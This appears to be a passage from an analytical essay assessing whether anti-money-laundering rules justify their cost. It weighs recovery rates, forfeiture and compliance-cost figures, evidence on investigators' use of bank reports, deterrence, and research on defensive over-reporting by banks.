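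Pol's worldwide estimate of $3 billion looks low, at least for recent years. It is close to the UN's incomplete count of $3.1 billion from a decade earlier. According to the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against forfeiture without a conviction, American federal forfeiture revenue was $2.2 billion in both 2020 and 2021, $2.8 billion in 2022 and $4.5 billion in 2023. That averages $2.9 billion a year, nearly as much as Pol's estimate, from one government.

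So two of Pol's three inputs probably push the ratio up, but not all his choices do. He also writes that criminals may keep up to 99.95 percent of their proceeds, which would mean a recovery rate of 0.05 percent and a ratio of 200.

Pol himself called the data "poorly validated", said that inconsistent methods were widespread, and concluded that his findings could not be definitive. But he argued that the gap between what the policy is supposed to do and what it achieves is so large that better data would not close it.

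### How far the ratio can move

The table below applies different recovery rates to Pol's figure of $3 trillion in criminal proceeds. It uses two cost figures, his $300 billion and the $206 billion from the 2023 LexisNexis survey.

| Recovery rate | Source of the rate | Money recovered | Ratio at $300 billion in costs | Ratio at $206 billion in costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Pol's lowest figure | $1.5 billion | 200 | 137 |
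| 0.1% | Pol's main estimate | $3 billion | 100 | 69 |
| 0.2% | UN, 2011 | $6 billion | 50 | 34 |
| 1.1% | Europol, 2016 | $33 billion | 9 | 6 |
| 2% | Europol, undated | $60 billion | 5 | 3.4 |
| 3.3% | Highest country rate in Pol's comparison | $99 billion | 3 | 2.1 |

The ratio of costs to recovered money depends far more on the recovery rate than on which of the two cost figures is used. Using Europol's 1.1 percent instead of Pol's 0.1 percent divides the ratio by 11, while using the lower cost figure reduces it by less than a third.

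The last three rows are only illustrations. They apply European or national rates to the whole world, although many countries have weaker courts, fewer investigators and less to confiscate. Europol's rate is also a share of its own estimate of criminal proceeds. If that estimate covers fewer crimes than the UN's, multiplying the rate by $3 trillion overstates recoveries. The true global ratio is therefore probably well above 9, but nobody has the records to say how far above.

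Governments would have to recover 10 percent of criminal proceeds to match costs of $300 billion, or about 7 percent to match costs of $206 billion. The recovery rates quoted above are all far lower.

### A check with American figures

The United States avoids this problem because its federal government publishes its forfeiture revenue. LexisNexis's estimate of American compliance costs in 2020, $35.2 billion, was about 16 times that year's federal forfeiture revenue. Its 2023 estimate of $61 billion, which includes Canadian costs, was about 14 times that year's revenue. Burton and Michel's estimate of $4.8 billion to $8 billion, which is probably too low, is 1.6 to 2.7 times the average annual revenue for 2020 to 2023.

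None of these ratios is near a hundred, but they are all calculated as if AML rules produced every dollar of federal forfeiture, which is far too generous. Police find cash in drug raids, and investigators trace money with search warrants, informants and tax records, and might do so without a bank report. Large corporate cases also add to the total. If a bank forfeits money over its own AML failings, for example, the total rises even though no launderer has lost anything. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's Oversight of Cash Seizure and Forfeiture* (2017) put forfeitures through the Justice Department's programme at more than $28 billion over ten years, and attributed some of the swings between years to large financial settlements.

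Using the LexisNexis costs, Pol's ratio of a hundred is right for the United States if about a sixth of forfeitures in 2020, or a seventh in 2023, came from AML work. That is quite possible, but it is also possible that bank records contribute to half of all large forfeitures, which would make the ratio around 30. Neither forfeiture total separates cases that began with a bank's report from the rest, so the hundredfold claim could be roughly right for the United States or several times too high.

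### What a ratio of costs to recoveries leaves out

The costs are also hard to attribute to AML law, since banks would do some of the same work without it. If AML duties caused only half of the $206 billion, every ratio in the last column of the table would halve. The corrections to the two sides would partly cancel out, and there is no good evidence on which is larger.

Some criminal money also can't be recovered because criminals spend much of what they earn on rent, food, cars and their own supplies. Pietschmann and Walker estimated that about 62 percent of gross profits from cocaine were available for laundering in 2009, and only 46 percent of the profits of retail dealers, who tend to live on what they make. Even a system that seized all laundered money would therefore recover well under 100 percent of proceeds. Counting only the profits available for laundering would raise a recovery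 rate of 0.2 percent of all cocaine profits slightly, to about 0.3 percent.

A more serious objection is that recovering money is only one purpose of the rules. For *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) asked policymakers, practitioners and prosecutors around the EU what the policy was for. Their answers included reducing laundering, reducing crime in general, confiscating assets, fighting drug crime and tax evasion, and complying with FATF's recommendations. A country could do well on some of these goals while confiscating very little.

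Deterred crime, in particular, leaves no money to seize, so comparing the cost of AML rules with the money recovered misses any benefit from deterrence. Pol largely accepts this, since he argues that AML policy should be judged by whether it reduces serious crime and the harm it causes. He uses the interception rate instead because the people who run the system never set measurable targets for reducing crime. That is a fair complaint, but the interception rate could still be misleading. The next section covers deterrence and the value of bank records to investigators.

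The ratio also compares compliance work, which an economist would count as a cost, with confiscation, which an economist would count as a transfer. When a court confiscates $1 million from a drug dealer, the state or the victims gain what the dealer loses, so society as a whole has neither more nor less than before. When a bank spends $1 million on compliance staff, it uses up working time that those people could have spent on something else.

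Whether the ratio of costs to confiscated money is 1 or 100, it can't show whether the rules are worthwhile, because confiscated money is a transfer and not in itself a gain to society. The gain, if there is one, consists of crimes prevented and victims who got their money back. Fines on banks are transfers too, so they don't belong in the total of resources used up. Marginal Revolution quotes Pol's estimate that authorities penalise businesses by another $8 billion a year. On his figures, governments collect more than twice as much from businesses that break AML rules as from the criminals the rules are aimed at, which is awkward for the system.

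### Why confiscation can look profitable to a government

Agencies that confiscate criminal money can accurately report that they bring in more than they spend if they count only public budgets. For example, if American federal agencies spent $1 billion a year to obtain the average forfeiture revenue of $2.9 billion, they would bring in $2.90 for every public dollar spent. Including LexisNexis's $35.2 billion estimate of private compliance costs would reduce that return to about eight cents per dollar.

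Both calculations are correct, but they suit different decisions. A finance minister deciding whether to hire ten more asset-recovery investigators should use the first, because banks will spend the same on compliance either way. The minister should still ask whether the new investigators would recover as much as the existing ones, who may already have taken the easiest cases. A legislature deciding whether to extend AML duties to another industry needs the second kind of calculation, because that industry's costs will not appear in any public budget.

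Agencies also have reasons to prefer the public figure. The Justice Department uses forfeited money to compensate victims and to fund its own work and that of state and local police, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The Institute for Justice reports that the federal government has passed more than $10.3 billion to state and local forces since 2000. A police chief whose budget depends on some of that money sees forfeiture as a source of income, and the banks' costs don't come out of that budget.

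Revenue is also a poor measure of success because an agency can raise it without hurting organised crime, by pursuing easy targets such as people with small amounts of cash who cannot afford a lawyer. *The Back-Door Governance of Crime* (Chistyakova, Wall and Bonino, 2019), a study of confiscation in the United Kingdom, found that confiscation had raised many questions about whether agencies can measure their own success and about how it affects society.

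### Which part of the claim holds up

The claim that businesses spend more on compliance than governments recover from criminals is hard to refute. Even if AML rules account for only half of the $206 billion and all of the money recovered, and the whole world matches Europol's 2 percent, costs are still 1.7 times recoveries. They become roughly equal only if every country instead matches the best rate in Pol's comparison, 3.3 percent. In the United States, even the lowest estimate of compliance costs, $4.8 billion, slightly exceeds federal forfeitures in 2023, which were $4.5 billion, the highest of the four years.

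The evidence also supports the claim that the recovery rate is low. Every global estimate is 2 percent or less, and the better-supported ones are below 1 percent.

The claim that costs are a hundred times the amount recovered is less well supported. It requires a high estimate of costs and either a very low estimate of recoveries or a strict view of which recoveries to credit to AML rules. Those assumptions may be right, but others that are just as defensible give a ratio of 50 or 30 from the same data.

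## Benefits that recovered money does not capture

Supporters of AML rules argue that confiscation is a small part of what the rules achieve, because they also deter people from profitable crimes, help investigators, bring in unpaid tax, expose corrupt officials and make sanctions enforceable. A large survey examines how the rules help investigators, but there is very little evidence on deterrence, which could be worth more than all the other benefits together.

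### What investigators do with the reports

The best test would compare similar cases in which investigators did and didn't have bank reports. But GAO found in 2022 that agencies largely do not collect data on how the reports affect case outcomes, according to ABA Banking Journal.

The next best evidence is a survey that GAO ran between November 2019 and March 2020. GAO sent it to 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, including the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the IRS's criminal investigation division. GAO asked about their work from 2015 to 2018, and about 57 percent replied.

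GAO estimated that 72 percent of staff who worked on existing investigations had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in them. The share was 59 percent for starting new investigations and 44 percent for prosecutions. Use varied by agency, from 95 percent of investigative staff at the IRS division to 60 percent at the federal prosecutors' offices. Among staff who used the reports at all, 89 percent of those with fraud cases used them for that work, compared with 74 percent for drug trafficking and 27 percent for human trafficking.

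The reports mainly save time. Without one, an investigator may need informants or surveillance to find out where a suspect banks, and then a subpoena for the records. Those records may point to a second bank, which requires another subpoena. One official told GAO this can take weeks or months. A SAR names the bank, which must hand over its supporting documents on request, without a subpoena. At least 74 percent of users said they had no other source for the information or only a less efficient one.

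These answers are good evidence that the reports are useful, but they don't show how useful. The 72 percent includes anyone who used a report even once in four years. Among people who used the reports in investigations, 26 percent almost always found relevant information about a suspect, 35 percent frequently did and 31 percent occasionally did. Investigators also get the reports free, so they have little reason to call them a waste. But the survey may miss some uses, because SARs are confidential and a prosecutor may never learn that one led to the bank records in the case.

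If this help were the only benefit, it would have to be worth as much as compliance costs. Agencies with direct access searched FinCEN's database for about 133,000 cases in 2018. Burton and Michel's lowest estimate of American compliance costs, $4.8 billion, comes to about $36,000 per case, and the LexisNexis estimate of $35.2 billion comes to about $265,000. These figures are rough, and both are too high because the count leaves out searches of the copies that some agencies download. Still, saving $36,000 means saving several months of an investigator's time, which seems plausible for a complex fraud but not for a routine name check.

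### Why a linked filing may not have caused the result

The most quoted figure on the value of the reports comes from the IRS, which reported that more than 83 percent of the criminal investigations it recommended for prosecution over three fiscal years had a primary subject with a related filing (*BSA data serves key role in investigating financial crimes*, 2023). The share rose to 87.3 percent for 2022 to 2024 (IRS, 2025) and 88.6 percent for 2023 to 2025 (IRS, *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*).

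In some of these cases the filings clearly mattered. Michael Little, a repeat tax fraudster, and his accomplices obtained at least $12.3 million in false refunds. The IRS credits the filings with identifying suspects, locating the crimes and helping agents seize the money. But the 83 percent includes every case with a related filing, regardless of how much the filing contributed.

About 67 percent of the investigations that the IRS opened in fiscal 2025 had a main suspect with at least one cash report, but businesses file millions of these reports each year on ordinary shops and restaurants. The IRS figures do not include the share of comparable business owners not under investigation who also had a report. If that share were 60 percent, the 67 percent would mean very little.

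The related filings behind the figure can also result from an investigation rather than prompt it. A bank may file a SAR on a customer because it received a subpoena about him or read about his arrest.

The share of investigations that began with a filing is a more useful number. The IRS (2026) put it at 11.7 percent for fiscal 2025, although its criminal investigation chief described the data as often the first sign that something is wrong. SARs started 89.3 percent of those investigations and cash reports 9.2 percent. Cash reports therefore started about 1 percent of all the agency's investigations, though they make up about three-quarters of all filings. Accounting Today's *IRS turns to bank data to investigate tax criminals* gives a higher figure from the previous chief, just over 28 percent of new cases in fiscal 2022, but he was counting everything his division's Bank Secrecy Act work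 had produced, which may be a broader measure.

The 11.7 percent could understate the benefit, because a report can keep a case that began with a tip from failing, or overstate it, because some of the cases that began with a report might have surfaced anyway. The share of cases in which a report changed the outcome is probably well below 89 percent, but the published data don't allow a much narrower estimate.

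The amounts seized are no better a guide. The IRS reported $7.7 billion in seizures for 2020 to 2022 and $799 million for 2023 to 2025, a fall of about 90 percent, while the share of cases with a linked filing rose. A few very large cases probably account for most of the earlier total.

### Tax, corruption and sanctions

If AML rules raise tax revenue, people whose accounts become visible to the authorities should declare more income than similar people whose accounts stay hidden. Judge and Kashyap point to an American programme that began in 2009 and offered reduced penalties to people who disclosed offshore accounts. More than 100,000 taxpayers used it and related schemes, and they paid over $11 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties.

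Presumably many participants feared that the IRS would find their accounts anyway, so the programme is decent evidence that financial transparency changes behaviour. As Judge and Kashyap acknowledge, it is also evidence of how much the existing rules had missed. So are the Panama Papers, because the information came from a 2016 leak of a law firm's files on shell companies. Governments in 24 jurisdictions recovered at least $1.36 billion in taxes and penalties after the leak.

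For corruption, the relevant evidence is how much stolen public money governments returned because a bank had reported it. The US Justice Department's Kleptocracy Asset Recovery Initiative, which pursues money stolen by foreign officials, had recovered or helped to recover about $1.7 billion by the end of 2021. That total does not separate cases that began with a bank's report from those that began with journalists, informants or foreign governments. It also excludes any money that officials did not steal because hiding it had become harder.

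The case is stronger for sanctions. A bank can block a sanctioned person's company only if it knows who owns it, and KYC checks collect that information. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, FinCEN reviewed about 7,000 reports and found 454 that described transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, officials and sanctioned people. Most of the 454 cited FinCEN's recent guidance, which suggests banks had responded to it. By March 2023, a task force of the United States and its allies had blocked or frozen more than $58 billion of sanctioned Russians' assets.

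It is less clear how much of that $58 billion depended on AML rules. Sanctions law would still have required banks to search for sanctioned names, though they would probably have done so more slowly and with worse information about ownership. Judge and Kashyap describe the AML system as one tool among many here and consider the overall effect of the sanctions uncertain. Measuring the benefit would require estimating how much banks would have frozen without their AML records, and whether freezing the money changed anyone's conduct.

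### Deterrence

AML rules could deter crime by making it less profitable. A drug wholesaler who pays a launderer 10 percent to make $1 million in cash usable keeps $900,000. If the rules make the launderer's work riskier and he raises his fee to 20 percent, the wholesaler keeps $800,000. The rules then work like a tax on crime, and some people should decide the crime is no longer worth the risk. The rules may also deter people who fear that the money will lead the police to them.

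The first kind of deterrence should show up in launderers' fees, and both kinds should show up in crime rates. In *Money Laundering*, Levi and Reuter (2006) found only anecdotal evidence of the rules' effects on fees and on offenders' willingness to commit crimes. The available data weakly suggested that the rules had no major effect on crime. Ferwerda (2018) reported that the theory had still not been widely tested empirically, and he could not estimate how much the rules had reduced laundering.

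A convincing test needs a comparison group, because crime rises and falls for many reasons besides AML rules. Comparing countries is difficult because almost all of them have adopted FATF's standards. The different adoption dates help a little, but a government that tightens its AML rules often strengthens its police in the same years.

Some researchers have tested the narrower question of whether people change how they move money to avoid a rule. Sharman (2025), in *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime*, describes a study in which Ferwerda and others looked for suspicious clusters of payments in anonymised data from Spar Nord, a Danish bank. They compared deposits just under a reporting threshold with deposits of nearby amounts. An unusual number just under the threshold would suggest structuring.

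The researchers found no clustering just below the threshold at Spar Nord, a Danish bank, though Karen Nershi had earlier found it in cryptocurrency trading. The Danish result is hard to interpret, because launderers can only stay under a threshold if they know what it is. Even clear clustering would show only that a rule had changed how criminals deposit their money, and they might still be committing just as many crimes.

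Researchers could use American data to test the effect on crime and convictions. GAO found that 20 of 52 state attorney general offices had direct access to FinCEN's database in 2018, and that the number of local agencies with access had grown by 19 percent in four years. Researchers could compare how results changed at agencies that gained access with how they changed at agencies still without it. They would have to account for the likelihood that the agencies that asked for access were already the most interested in pursuing financial crime.

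### Two verdicts on the whole system

Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, found evidence that the system helps law enforcement act against criminal enterprises, but no evidence that money laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?*, the evidence of help to law enforcement comes from the United States, where suspicious activity reports (SARs) often add details or corroboration to investigations of drug traffickers, human smugglers and others.

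Nazzari and Reuter give several reasons for the system's failure. The countries that pushed for it have not carried out important parts of it themselves. The United States, for example, has not extended AML duties to lawyers. Regulators have supervised banks poorly, and large banks have repeatedly failed to meet their obligations. Nearly every large American and West European bank has paid a fine for AML violations, and many of the violations involved the board of directors. Banks also have a conflict of interest, because handling launderers' business can be very profitable.

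They also argue that most laundering schemes are simple and that drug dealers may not need a bank, because they spend much of their cash directly. If so, even perfect monitoring of banks would miss much of the money.

Fines are ambiguous evidence of failure, because they also show that supervisors catch some violations. The scale of some violations is clearer evidence. According to The Regulatory Review, the Justice Department found that TD Bank had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion in transactions over ten years, although the bank's AML programme looked adequate on paper. Even a failure that large does not show whether the rules would work if banks followed them.

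When Nazzari and Reuter presented their paper at the Bahamas conference, FATF's vice-president, Jeremy Weil, disputed their verdict. He called the system a work in progress and said the next round of country evaluations would put more weight on effectiveness. But that is a promise, and the system has already had 35 years to produce results. A stronger objection was that nobody knows how much worse laundering would have been without AML rules. Sharman notes that Nazzari and Reuter themselves say the evidence is too poor to support more than a tentative verdict.

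Judge and Kashyap attempt that comparison. They admit it requires speculation, partly because the law stops investigators from revealing when and how they use the reports. They conclude that without the current system, law enforcement would cost more and catch fewer criminals. They also have no doubt that the system helps deter crime.

The GAO survey and the IRS cases support the conclusion about law enforcement, but the claim about deterrence has much less evidence behind it. Catching more criminals plausibly deters some others, though that reasoning doesn't show how many. Comparing the current system with a world without any AML rules is also an easy test for it to pass. Basic duties to identify customers and keep records for investigators may provide much of the benefit, but the comparison credits the whole system, including reports that nobody reads.

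The two verdicts are compatible because police can use bank reports to convict more traffickers while the total amount of laundering stays the same, for instance if other traffickers take over the customers. The disagreement is mostly about whether helping investigators is enough to call the system a success, which depends on what the help is worth compared with its cost.

### Ferwerda's attempt to add up costs and benefits

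Ferwerda tried to compare costs with benefits directly to judge whether European countries should continue with AML policy, so he left out what they had already spent on setting it up. He listed the continuing costs and benefits and asked ministries, supervisors and other agencies in 27 EU countries for figures on them.

No country could supply all the figures, so Ferwerda built a hypothetical country with 10 million people and American prices, adjusted each available figure to its size and price level, and averaged the results. The annual costs came to about €44.1 million, including €22.1 million for businesses' duties and €14.3 million for supervision. The rest went to policymaking, police, courts, prisons and the agency that receives the reports. He could not put a price on lost privacy or on delays to legitimate customers.

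He could measure only one benefit, about €0.47 million in confiscated money. This figure excludes money taken from criminals who laundered their own proceeds, because courts might have confiscated it through a conviction for the original crime. Five other benefits remained unknown: fines on launderers, less laundering, fewer predicate crimes, less damage to the economy and less risk to the financial sector.

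The measured costs are 93 times the measured benefit. This is close to Pol's ratio of a hundred only by coincidence, because Ferwerda's inputs are different and very rough. His estimate for supervision could be anywhere from €0.3 million to €112 million. The figure for businesses comes from a single Dutch estimate and is probably far too low. Even Burton and Michel's lowest American estimate would be about $150 million when scaled to 10 million people.

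Ferwerda did not conclude that the policy fails. On his figures, the unknown benefits would have to be worth about €43.7 million a year, or €4.37 per resident, to cover the costs. With the higher American figure for businesses, the amount would still be under €20 per resident. Preventing a modest amount of serious crime could be worth that much, so whether the policy is worthwhile depends almost entirely on the benefits he left blank in his table.

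### How much crime the rules would have to prevent

The same reasoning works for the whole world. Since nobody can measure how much crime AML rules prevent, it helps to calculate how much they would have to prevent to justify their cost:

required fall in crime = annual cost of the rules ÷ annual harm from crime

If the harm from crime equals the $3 trillion that Pol gives for criminal proceeds, and the rules cost the LexisNexis total of $206 billion, then they pay for themselves if they reduce crime by $206 billion ÷ $3 trillion, or about 7 percent. The table shows how this percentage changes with the assumed harm, and what it is if AML law causes only half the spending.

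| Annual harm from crime | Fall needed if the rules cost $206 billion | Fall needed if the rules cost $103 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 41% | 21% |
| $1 trillion | 21% | 10% |
| $3 trillion | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| $6 trillion | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| $10 trillion | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Harm could be well above or below $3 trillion, because proceeds measure what criminals earn, not what their victims suffer. When someone evades $10,000 in tax, others have to make up the money, so much of the sum is a transfer. If tax evasion makes up most of the $3 trillion, the harm may be much smaller. But a $10,000 drug sale may lead to addiction or a killing, which does far more harm than the price reflects. People who think organised crime mostly does this kind of damage will find the rules easier to justify than people who think most dirty money is unpaid tax.

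The calculation also assumes that criminals stopped from committing one crime don't commit another instead. If a fraudster gives up online scams and takes up burglary, only the difference in harm counts as a benefit. Benefits from sanctions have the opposite effect, because any value they have reduces the amount of crime that the rules need to prevent.

### Not shown to work, and shown not to work

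The existing data would not show a 7 percent fall in crime, because the UN's estimate of criminal proceeds is too rough to reveal even a much larger change. Nazzari and Reuter's finding of no evidence of a decline is therefore as consistent with rules that easily pay for themselves as with rules that prevent nothing.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether AML rules work. Showing that they don't would take a study precise enough to rule out even the small fall in laundering needed to cover the rules' costs. No estimate of total laundering comes close to that precision.

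Launderers' fees could provide a better test. Suppose, for illustration, that every 10 percent cut in what criminals keep reduces crime by 5 percent. A 7 percent fall in crime would then require a 14 percent cut. The wholesaler who kept $900,000 would be left with about $774,000, which means his launderer's fee would have to rise from 10 percent to about 23 percent. Police should be able to notice a rise that large from informants and court cases. The lack of evidence that laundering has become more expensive therefore counts somewhat against a large deterrent effect, although fear of arrest could deter people without changing the fee.

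The evidence is even weaker for any single extension of the rules. If a new duty costs $1 billion a year and crime does $3 trillion of harm, the duty pays for itself by preventing about 0.03 percent of that harm, a change too small to show up in any crime statistic. To learn whether the duty worked, a government would have to test it directly, for example by applying it to some firms or regions first and comparing the investigations that followed with those elsewhere.

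## Why penalties produce more reports rather than better ones

Investigators value bank reports but may not need as many as they get. Regulators can punish a bank for failing to report a suspicious transaction, but they almost never punish it for reporting a harmless one, so a bank that is unsure has good reason to file. Filing mainly to avoid a penalty, whatever the report's value to investigators, is called defensive reporting.

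### The bank's choice

Suppose an analyst has finished reviewing an alert and still can't tell whether the customer is a criminal. Let p be the probability that the transaction involves a crime and c the cost of filing a report. Let F be the expected penalty for silence if there was a crime, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the authorities find the omission. Filing costs c, and silence costs p × F on average, so the bank should file when

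p > c ÷ F.

With a filing cost of $100 and an expected penalty of $1 million, the threshold is 0.01 percent, so the bank should report any transaction with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of involving a crime. If the expected penalty rises to $10 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 100,000. The threshold does not depend on whether an investigator would want the report.

A filing cost of $100 is realistic, because the bank has already paid for the investigation when it decides whether to file. FinCEN estimated that completing a SAR takes between half an hour and three hours, as the economist Előd Takáts reported in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006). At Burton and Michel's figure of $62 an hour, that costs $31 to $186. If the bank doesn't file, the analyst still has to write a note justifying the decision. If the note costs $60, filing costs only $40 more than not filing, and the threshold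 at $1 million falls to 0.004 percent.

Greg Baer, testifying to the Senate on behalf of banks in 2018, compared the system to a police force that punishes officers mainly for tickets they did not write (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). FinCEN had raised the same concern in 2005, warning that banks increasingly believed the way to avoid scrutiny was to file more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious, and that investigators would suffer if this continued.

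The expected penalty for one missed report is usually well below $1 million. GAO found that examiners cited about 23 percent of banks for violations each year from fiscal 2015 to 2018. Only a small percentage of those violations involved weaknesses in the bank's overall AML programme, the kind of violation that can require formal enforcement. But a bank can't know which customer will end up in a scandal, so its compliance staff may act as if the penalty were much larger.

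### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

Takáts showed that higher fines can leave investigators with less information. In his model, a bank pays to examine a transaction, sees either a strong or a weak sign of laundering, and decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report.

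Suppose that 1 percent of transactions are laundering and that the sign is right 90 percent of the time. Out of 10,000 transactions, the bank would see the following.

| Sign | Laundering | Lawful | Share that is laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Weak | 10 | 8,910 | 0.11% |
| All transactions | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

If the bank files only when the sign is strong, about one report in 12 concerns laundering, and investigators can concentrate on 1,080 transactions. If it files on every transaction, investigators do no better than if they picked transactions at random.

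The size of the fine determines which of these happens. Suppose that filing costs $100 and the government uncovers one in 200 cases of unreported laundering. Filing on a weak sign then becomes cheaper than silence once the fine exceeds

$100 ÷ (0.00112 × 0.005) ≈ $17.8 million.

A fine can also be too low. If it costs the bank $10 to examine each transaction, any fine below about $460,000 makes it cheaper not to examine them. When the fine is neither too low nor too high, the bank examines its transactions and reports only the suspicious ones, which is what the government wants.

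When banks report everything, the government prosecutes no more laundering than when they report nothing. Society is worse off, because the banks have paid to examine transactions and file reports.

Takáts also concluded that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. He reasoned that the government investigates harmful crimes harder, so it finds more of the cases that banks missed, and the same fine frightens banks more. If the government in the example uncovered one case in 100, the highest useful fine would halve to $8.9 million. He therefore thought Congress may have been wrong to raise fines in the USA PATRIOT Act.

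He also proposed charging banks for each report. A $100 fee would double the cost of filing, so the fine in the original example could rise to about $36 million before the bank started reporting everything. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, because the fee only has to make each additional report more expensive to file.

The model probably overstates the harm from useless reports. A real SAR contains a written account of what the bank saw, so investigators can tell a strong report from a weak one. Many investigators also search the database by name, so useless reports about other people do them little harm. Useless reports do the most damage when an agency reads through new filings to find cases it doesn't know about.

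American data fit the model but don't prove it. FinCEN's fines for neglecting SAR duties rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and the number of reports rose steeply. Money laundering prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999. But prosecutors may have had other priorities after September 11, and Takáts himself called the evidence scattered.

### How many reports banks file, and why the number grew

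By commonly cited counts, the number of American SARs grew about 60-fold in 26 years, from just over 60,000 in 1996, when the form was introduced, to 280,000 in 2002, 1.7 million in 2014 and 3.6 million in 2022.

Two counts show that suspicious activity reports increased in 2025, but their totals differ. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.8 million, up from 4.7 million the year before. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) cites FinCEN data for a total of 4.1 million, up 8 percent. The difference between fiscal and calendar years is too small to explain the gap. FinCEN's annual review also gives 4.3 million for fiscal 2022, well above the usual figure of 3.6 million, so the lower 2025 figure is probably more comparable with the older counts.

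Part of the increase came from Congress and FinCEN extending the reporting duty to more kinds of business, rather than from fear of penalties. Takáts attributed much of the growth after 2001 to newcomers such as casinos and money transmitters. But banks and credit unions filed 2.2 million of the 4.1 million reports in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars. Even if they had filed every report in 1996, their total would have grown about 36-fold by then.

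Fraud has also changed. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN helped freeze stolen funds that included $91 million from business email compromise, in which a fraudster tricks a company into paying the wrong account, and $21 million from account takeovers. A bank that reports a hijacked account is probably not filing defensively. Detection has improved too, because software can check every electronic payment, whereas a teller in 1996 might have noticed only the unusual ones.

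Inflation explains less of the growth in SARs than of the growth in cash reports. American prices have roughly doubled since 1996, but GAO reports that doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut banks' SARs by 21 percent in 2018, compared with 65 percent for cash reports.

The ten largest filers submitted about 45 percent of SARs in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). They averaged more than 200,000 each, so a policy change at a few compliance departments could noticeably change the national total.

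Researchers cannot tell from these counts how many reports are defensive. They would have to know why a bank filed each report, or compare banks under more pressure with banks under less.

### What the banks' own survey found

The most quoted evidence of waste comes from the banks. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, surveyed 19 of its member banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). The banks ranged in size from about $50 billion to more than $500 billion in assets. Together they employed more than 14,000 people on AML compliance and spent about $2.4 billion on it. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs, or about one report for every 25 alerts.

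Only some of the banks tracked whether law enforcement followed up on their reports. Among those that did, the median bank heard back on 4 percent of its SARs. For cash reports, the average was 0.44 percent.

The Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby, later simplified this result by saying that only about 4 percent of the 640,000 SARs led to any follow-up. But the 4 percent is a median across the banks that kept records, and the banks that file the most could have a much higher or lower rate. The survey also counted follow-up only when an agency contacted the bank. An investigator who finds everything he needs in a report may never contact the bank, so the survey undercounts useful reports.

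The Bank Policy Institute, which wants lighter duties for its members, used the figure to argue that examiners make banks investigate irrelevant matters. Its interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the government could easily have published better ones. GAO found that the Treasury and some law enforcement agencies measured things like how many reports led to investigations but did not consistently share the results, although banks had asked for this feedback. Without it, even a bank that wants to file fewer and better reports has to guess which ones to drop.

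### Inspections in Italy

If pressure from supervisors leads only to defensive reporting, the extra reports should be mostly worthless. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with data on 736 Italian banks, 325 of which inspectors visited in 2012 and 2013.

The researchers measured how each inspected bank's reporting changed from the quarters before the visit to the quarters after it, and compared this with the change at uninspected banks. Inspectors do not choose banks at random, so the researchers gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, region and past reporting.

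Banks filed about 18 percent more reports after an inspection. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, rates each one's risk. By its ratings, the average inspected bank filed about 1.7 more high-risk and 1.6 more low-risk reports per quarter. Almost all of the increase came from inspections that led to disciplinary action, which could be as mild as a letter of reprimand.

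This is good evidence against the simplest version of the crying wolf story, because the quality of reports did not fall, though it did not clearly rise either. The share of reports that banks themselves labelled high-risk rose by about 7 percentage points after an inspection, but the share the agency rated high-risk did not change significantly. Gara and colleagues suggest that banks may have tried harder, or may have wanted to look as if they had.

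One reason for caution is that the researchers work at the Bank of Italy and its financial intelligence unit, the two bodies that carry out the inspections. Another is that the agency rates each report's risk when it arrives, and a report rated high-risk may still produce nothing useful.

The result is compatible with Takáts's model, in which more pressure improves reporting until the fines become excessive. Italian banks may have been below that point, since the median bank filed only two reports a quarter. American banks in 2025 filed about seven times as many reports per resident as Italian banks did in 2012 and 2013, so the same pressure could have a worse effect in the United States.

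How supervisors apply pressure may also affect the quality of reports. Gara and colleagues cite Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden's comparison of the United States and the Netherlands after both gave banks more discretion over what to report. Reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors preferred to educate banks, while banks in the United States, where supervisors preferred harsh sanctions, just filed more reports. Two countries are too few to show that the style of supervision caused the difference.

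### Reports and convictions in the European Union

The obvious next question is whether more reports lead to more convictions. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, collected figures for the 28 countries then in the EU. They compared the reports filed each year from 2006 to 2014 with money laundering convictions one to five years later, using the equation

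convictions = A × reports^β,

with both measured per 100,000 people. A stands for how good a country is at turning reports into convictions. The exponent β shows how convictions respond to reports. If β is 1, doubling the reports doubles the convictions, and if β is 0, it changes nothing.

The researchers first treated each country in each year as a separate observation and found values of β between 0.27 and 0.49, so a country with twice as many reports had about 20 to 40 percent more convictions. But countries differ in their laws and courts. When they gave each country its own value of A, β rose to as much as 0.80, which would mean 74 percent more convictions for twice as many reports.

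That comparison is seriously flawed because reports and convictions both rose over the period, with reports per head more than tripling in the average country. Political pressure could have led banks to file more reports and prosecutors to take on more laundering cases, without either increase causing the other. Allowing for a common upward trend as well reduced β to between −0.27 and 0.18, and none of the values differed significantly from zero.

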